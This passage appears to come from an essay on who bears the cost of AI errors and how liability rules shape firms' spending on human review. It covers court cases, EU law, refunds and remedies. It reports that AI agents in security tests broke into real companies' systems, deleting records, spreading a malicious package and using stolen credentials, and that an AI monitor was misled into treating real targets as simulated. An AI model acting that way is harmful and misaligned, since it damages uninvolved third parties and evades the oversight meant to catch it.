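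Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded the government for a faulty report without a court case. The 2025 report, on the computer system that automates welfare penalties, contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to papers that don't exist, according to CFO Dive. The refund was A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or 22%, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The government kept the substance of the report but published another corrected version in February 2026.

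A refund of this size can justify careful checking if a firm expects someone to catch its mistakes. Suppose checking every reference would have taken 40 hours at A$300 an hour, or A$12,000. That would have been worth paying if Deloitte faced more than about a 12% chance of having to give the refund, and the threshold would have been lower still if it counted the damage to its reputation. But the government learned of the errors from the press, and a client whose reports nobody else reads might never have known to ask for its money back.

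On 9 June 2026, in probably the most important ruling of the year, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). It rejected Google's arguments that users know AI can be wrong and that they can check for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google said it planned to appeal (Texas Guardian, *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*). If the ruling stands, a firm in Google's position can't make readers responsible for checking its summaries by adding a warning.

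The ruling also helps people who had no contract with the firm. Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the chatbot, whereas the publishers were harmed by statements Google's AI showed to other people.

### Why small losses stay with customers

A customer can't claim compensation for a mistake she doesn't notice. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that a policy invented by an AI looks just like a real one when it comes through a firm's own support channel. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) adds that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent checking, which few customers can do.

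A customer who notices the mistake has to decide whether a claim is worth the trouble. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, exchanged emails with the airline for about three months, paid a C$125 fee to the tribunal and presented the case without a lawyer. The ruling came 15 months after the flight. If all this took 20 hours, the damages came to about C$33 an hour. A successful claim for C$100 would have brought C$5 an hour for the same work.

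Customers could share the work by suing as a group, but many firms' terms rule this out. Levine (*Spotify Payola Class Action*, July 2026) reported that an American judge had dismissed a group claim against Spotify and sent the dispute to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator hears each customer's case separately. The case wasn't about AI errors, but the same kind of contract term would block group claims over a faulty support agent.

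A regulator can recover losses that are too small for anyone to sue over. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission began sending $15.8 million to 2.1 million customers of the finance app Cleo AI, or about $7.50 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Cleo AI Refunds* (2026). That dispute was about the company's promises of cash advances, not mistakes by an AI. Regulators can bring only a limited number of such cases, so a firm that makes many small errors may never face one.

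These obstacles determine whether liability leads to more oversight. On easy tickets, the shop has a financial reason to review only if each error costs it more than $56 on average. If every harmed customer claimed $100 and won, the shop would review everything. If each claim instead cost the shop $200, including the award, fees and staff time, it would start reviewing once more than 28% of harmed customers claimed. A firm also loses money when unhappy customers leave, so it may review even if fewer claim, but customers will leave over a mistake only if they realise the firm made one.

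The customer's position is weaker if her own AI agent makes the mistake, such as buying the wrong flight. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections in such cases "murky". The customer chose to use the agent, so the seller may owe her nothing.

### Harm to people who agreed to nothing

AI agents can also harm companies that have no connection with the firm running them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In the tests, each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

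In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used stolen login details to get into a security company's database.

These companies couldn't have protected themselves by reading a contract or choosing a more careful supplier. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two of them hadn't noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them. If Anthropic hadn't told them, they might have borne the whole loss without knowing who had caused it. Anthropic was helping them repair the damage, but it didn't say in its July account who paid. It also acknowledged that checking the internet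 connections before the tests could have helped prevent the incidents. Such checks should cost very little compared with the harm.

OpenAI had a similar incident in July, when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) notes that the victim normally pays for the clean-up in such a case. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to repay people's and organisations' losses and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

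California alleges that 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions. The penalty would be $44 million if each action counted as a violation, or $1.75 million if each agent counted once. OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed report, notified those affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab has the same problem. The court hasn't decided the case.

### The law in December 2026

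Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 26, a firm that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties aren't in force yet. The EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight kinds of use listed in the Act's Annex III (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The remaining high-risk systems, mostly parts of regulated products, have until August 2028. Since August 2026, though, firms have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

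The list in Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and education, but not ordinary customer service, so the Act won't require the shop to review its refunds. But a firm that repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties as well as its own, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. This would apply to a shop that used its support agent to screen job applicants.

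The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. But it covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so customers with purely financial losses, such as a refused refund or a more expensive flight, still have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

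Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Utah has had a similar rule for consumer-protection cases since 2024. These laws rule out the argument that Air Canada tried, but a harmed customer still has to notice the mistake, bring a case and prove it.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

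In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police concluded that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

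Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who oversee AI agents. When OpenAI introduced its agent, it told users "you're always in control", but Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done. They recommend that firms assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to intervene, and give them access to records of what went wrong.

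Having a reviewer who can take the blame also changes how much a firm will spend on oversight. Suppose an uncaught error on an easy ticket costs the shop $60 and the customer $40. A careful review still costs $2. A nominal reviewer, who clicks "approve" without looking, costs $0.20 a ticket and catches no errors.

| | Cost to the shop if it always bears $60 | Cost to the shop if having a reviewer cuts its share to $20 | Cost to everyone |
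|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $3.50 | $3.50 | $5.50 |
| Nominal review | $3.70 | $1.70 | $5.70 |
| Careful review | $3.34 | $2.94 | $3.74 |

The shop pays for careful review unless it can use the reviewer to reduce its share of the losses. In that case, nominal review saves the shop $1.24 a ticket but raises the combined cost to everyone by $1.96 a ticket.

The law limits how far a firm can shift blame to the person who reviews its AI's output. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so a firm can't simply tell a customer to seek compensation from the reviewer. But it may be able to cite the review as evidence of reasonable care, and it can blame the reviewer in public to protect its reputation. Some professionals, such as doctors who aren't employees of the hospital, may have to pay for a mistake themselves. A court could remove much of the temptation to blame reviewers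 by asking how long the reviewer had for each output and how many errors she caught.

### What each remedy would fix

Governments could respond in several ways, and only some of them would lead the shop to check its easy tickets.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Effect on the shop's review of easy tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for the full loss | Customers bear the cost of errors | The shop reviews if enough customers claim |
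| Compulsory insurance | Firms can't pay for a disaster | More review if careful firms pay lower premiums |
| Required review | Firms skip checks | The shop hires a reviewer, who may not check |
| Incident disclosure | Victims don't know what happened | More customers can claim |
| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Taxes make machines artificially cheap | Review becomes somewhat cheaper |
| Tax on automation | Firms ignore the sales their rivals lose | None |

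Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters as well as everyday errors. The strictest version makes a firm pay for every mistake, however careful the firm was, which could delay useful systems. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions at night, when nobody else would. Each answer is worth $5 to the customer and $1 to the shop, and mistakes cost customers an average of $2 per answer. Together, the shop and its customers gain $4 per answer. But if the shop has to pay for the mistakes, it loses $1 per answer and will drop the service unless it can charge for it. A rule that makes the shop pay only when it was careless would avoid this, but customers would then have to prove carelessness.

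**Compulsory insurance.** Liability has little effect on a firm that can't pay. Suppose a start-up with $1 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year would halve that risk and prevent an average of $250,000 of harm a year. But the start-up can lose at most $1 million, so the safeguard saves it an average of only $5,000 a year. If it had to buy full insurance and the premium matched the risk, the safeguard would cut its premium by $250,000 a year, more than the safeguard costs. But premiums are hard to set because insurers have little experience of AI disasters and the models change every few months, so insurers may charge careful and careless firms the same.

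**Required review.** A legal requirement for review can become a formality, as the table on nominal reviewers shows. If nobody measures how many errors the reviewer catches, a firm can comply for $0.20 a ticket. A better law would set a minimum catch rate, which an inspector could test by planting errors. It would also have to specify whether an AI can be the reviewer. Anthropic found that one kind of AI monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

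Required review can also cost too much. The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. That is about 8 to 13 cents per decision for a firm that makes 300,000 decisions with a system, and about €8 to €13 for a firm that makes 3,000. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only delayed its requirements.

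Incident disclosure would help most in cases like Anthropic's, where the victims hadn't noticed anything. The main objection is that it can punish firms for looking for incidents. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and found a fourth in August among records the first search had missed. A less careful company would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. Disclosure can also give victims and regulators the evidence they need to sue. Lower penalties for incidents that firms find and report themselves would reduce this problem, but would also let some firms off lightly.

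**Equal taxes on labour and capital.** Reviewers are workers, so lower taxes on labour would also make oversight cheaper. If the government abolished a 25% tax on labour and the whole saving went to the shop, reviewing an easy ticket would cost $1.50 instead of $2. The shop would then review easy tickets if it bore more than $42 of each $100 loss, down from $56, so a shop that bears only $20 still wouldn't review them. The government would also have to replace the lost revenue, and taxing machinery more to do so could discourage investment that raises wages.

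In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example of seven firms, a tax of $30 a day for each worker replaced by automation would make each firm take into account the sales its rivals lose when it automates, and each would stop at 35 replacements instead of 65. But the tax would have to identify replaced workers, which is hard when a company shrinks by not filling vacancies. It would also fall on good and bad automation alike. A tax of $4.50 a ticket would raise the total cost of handling an easy ticket with a carefully reviewed agent from $3.74 to $8.24, just above the $8 it costs with a person. The shop would owe the same tax whether or not anyone checked the agent's work.
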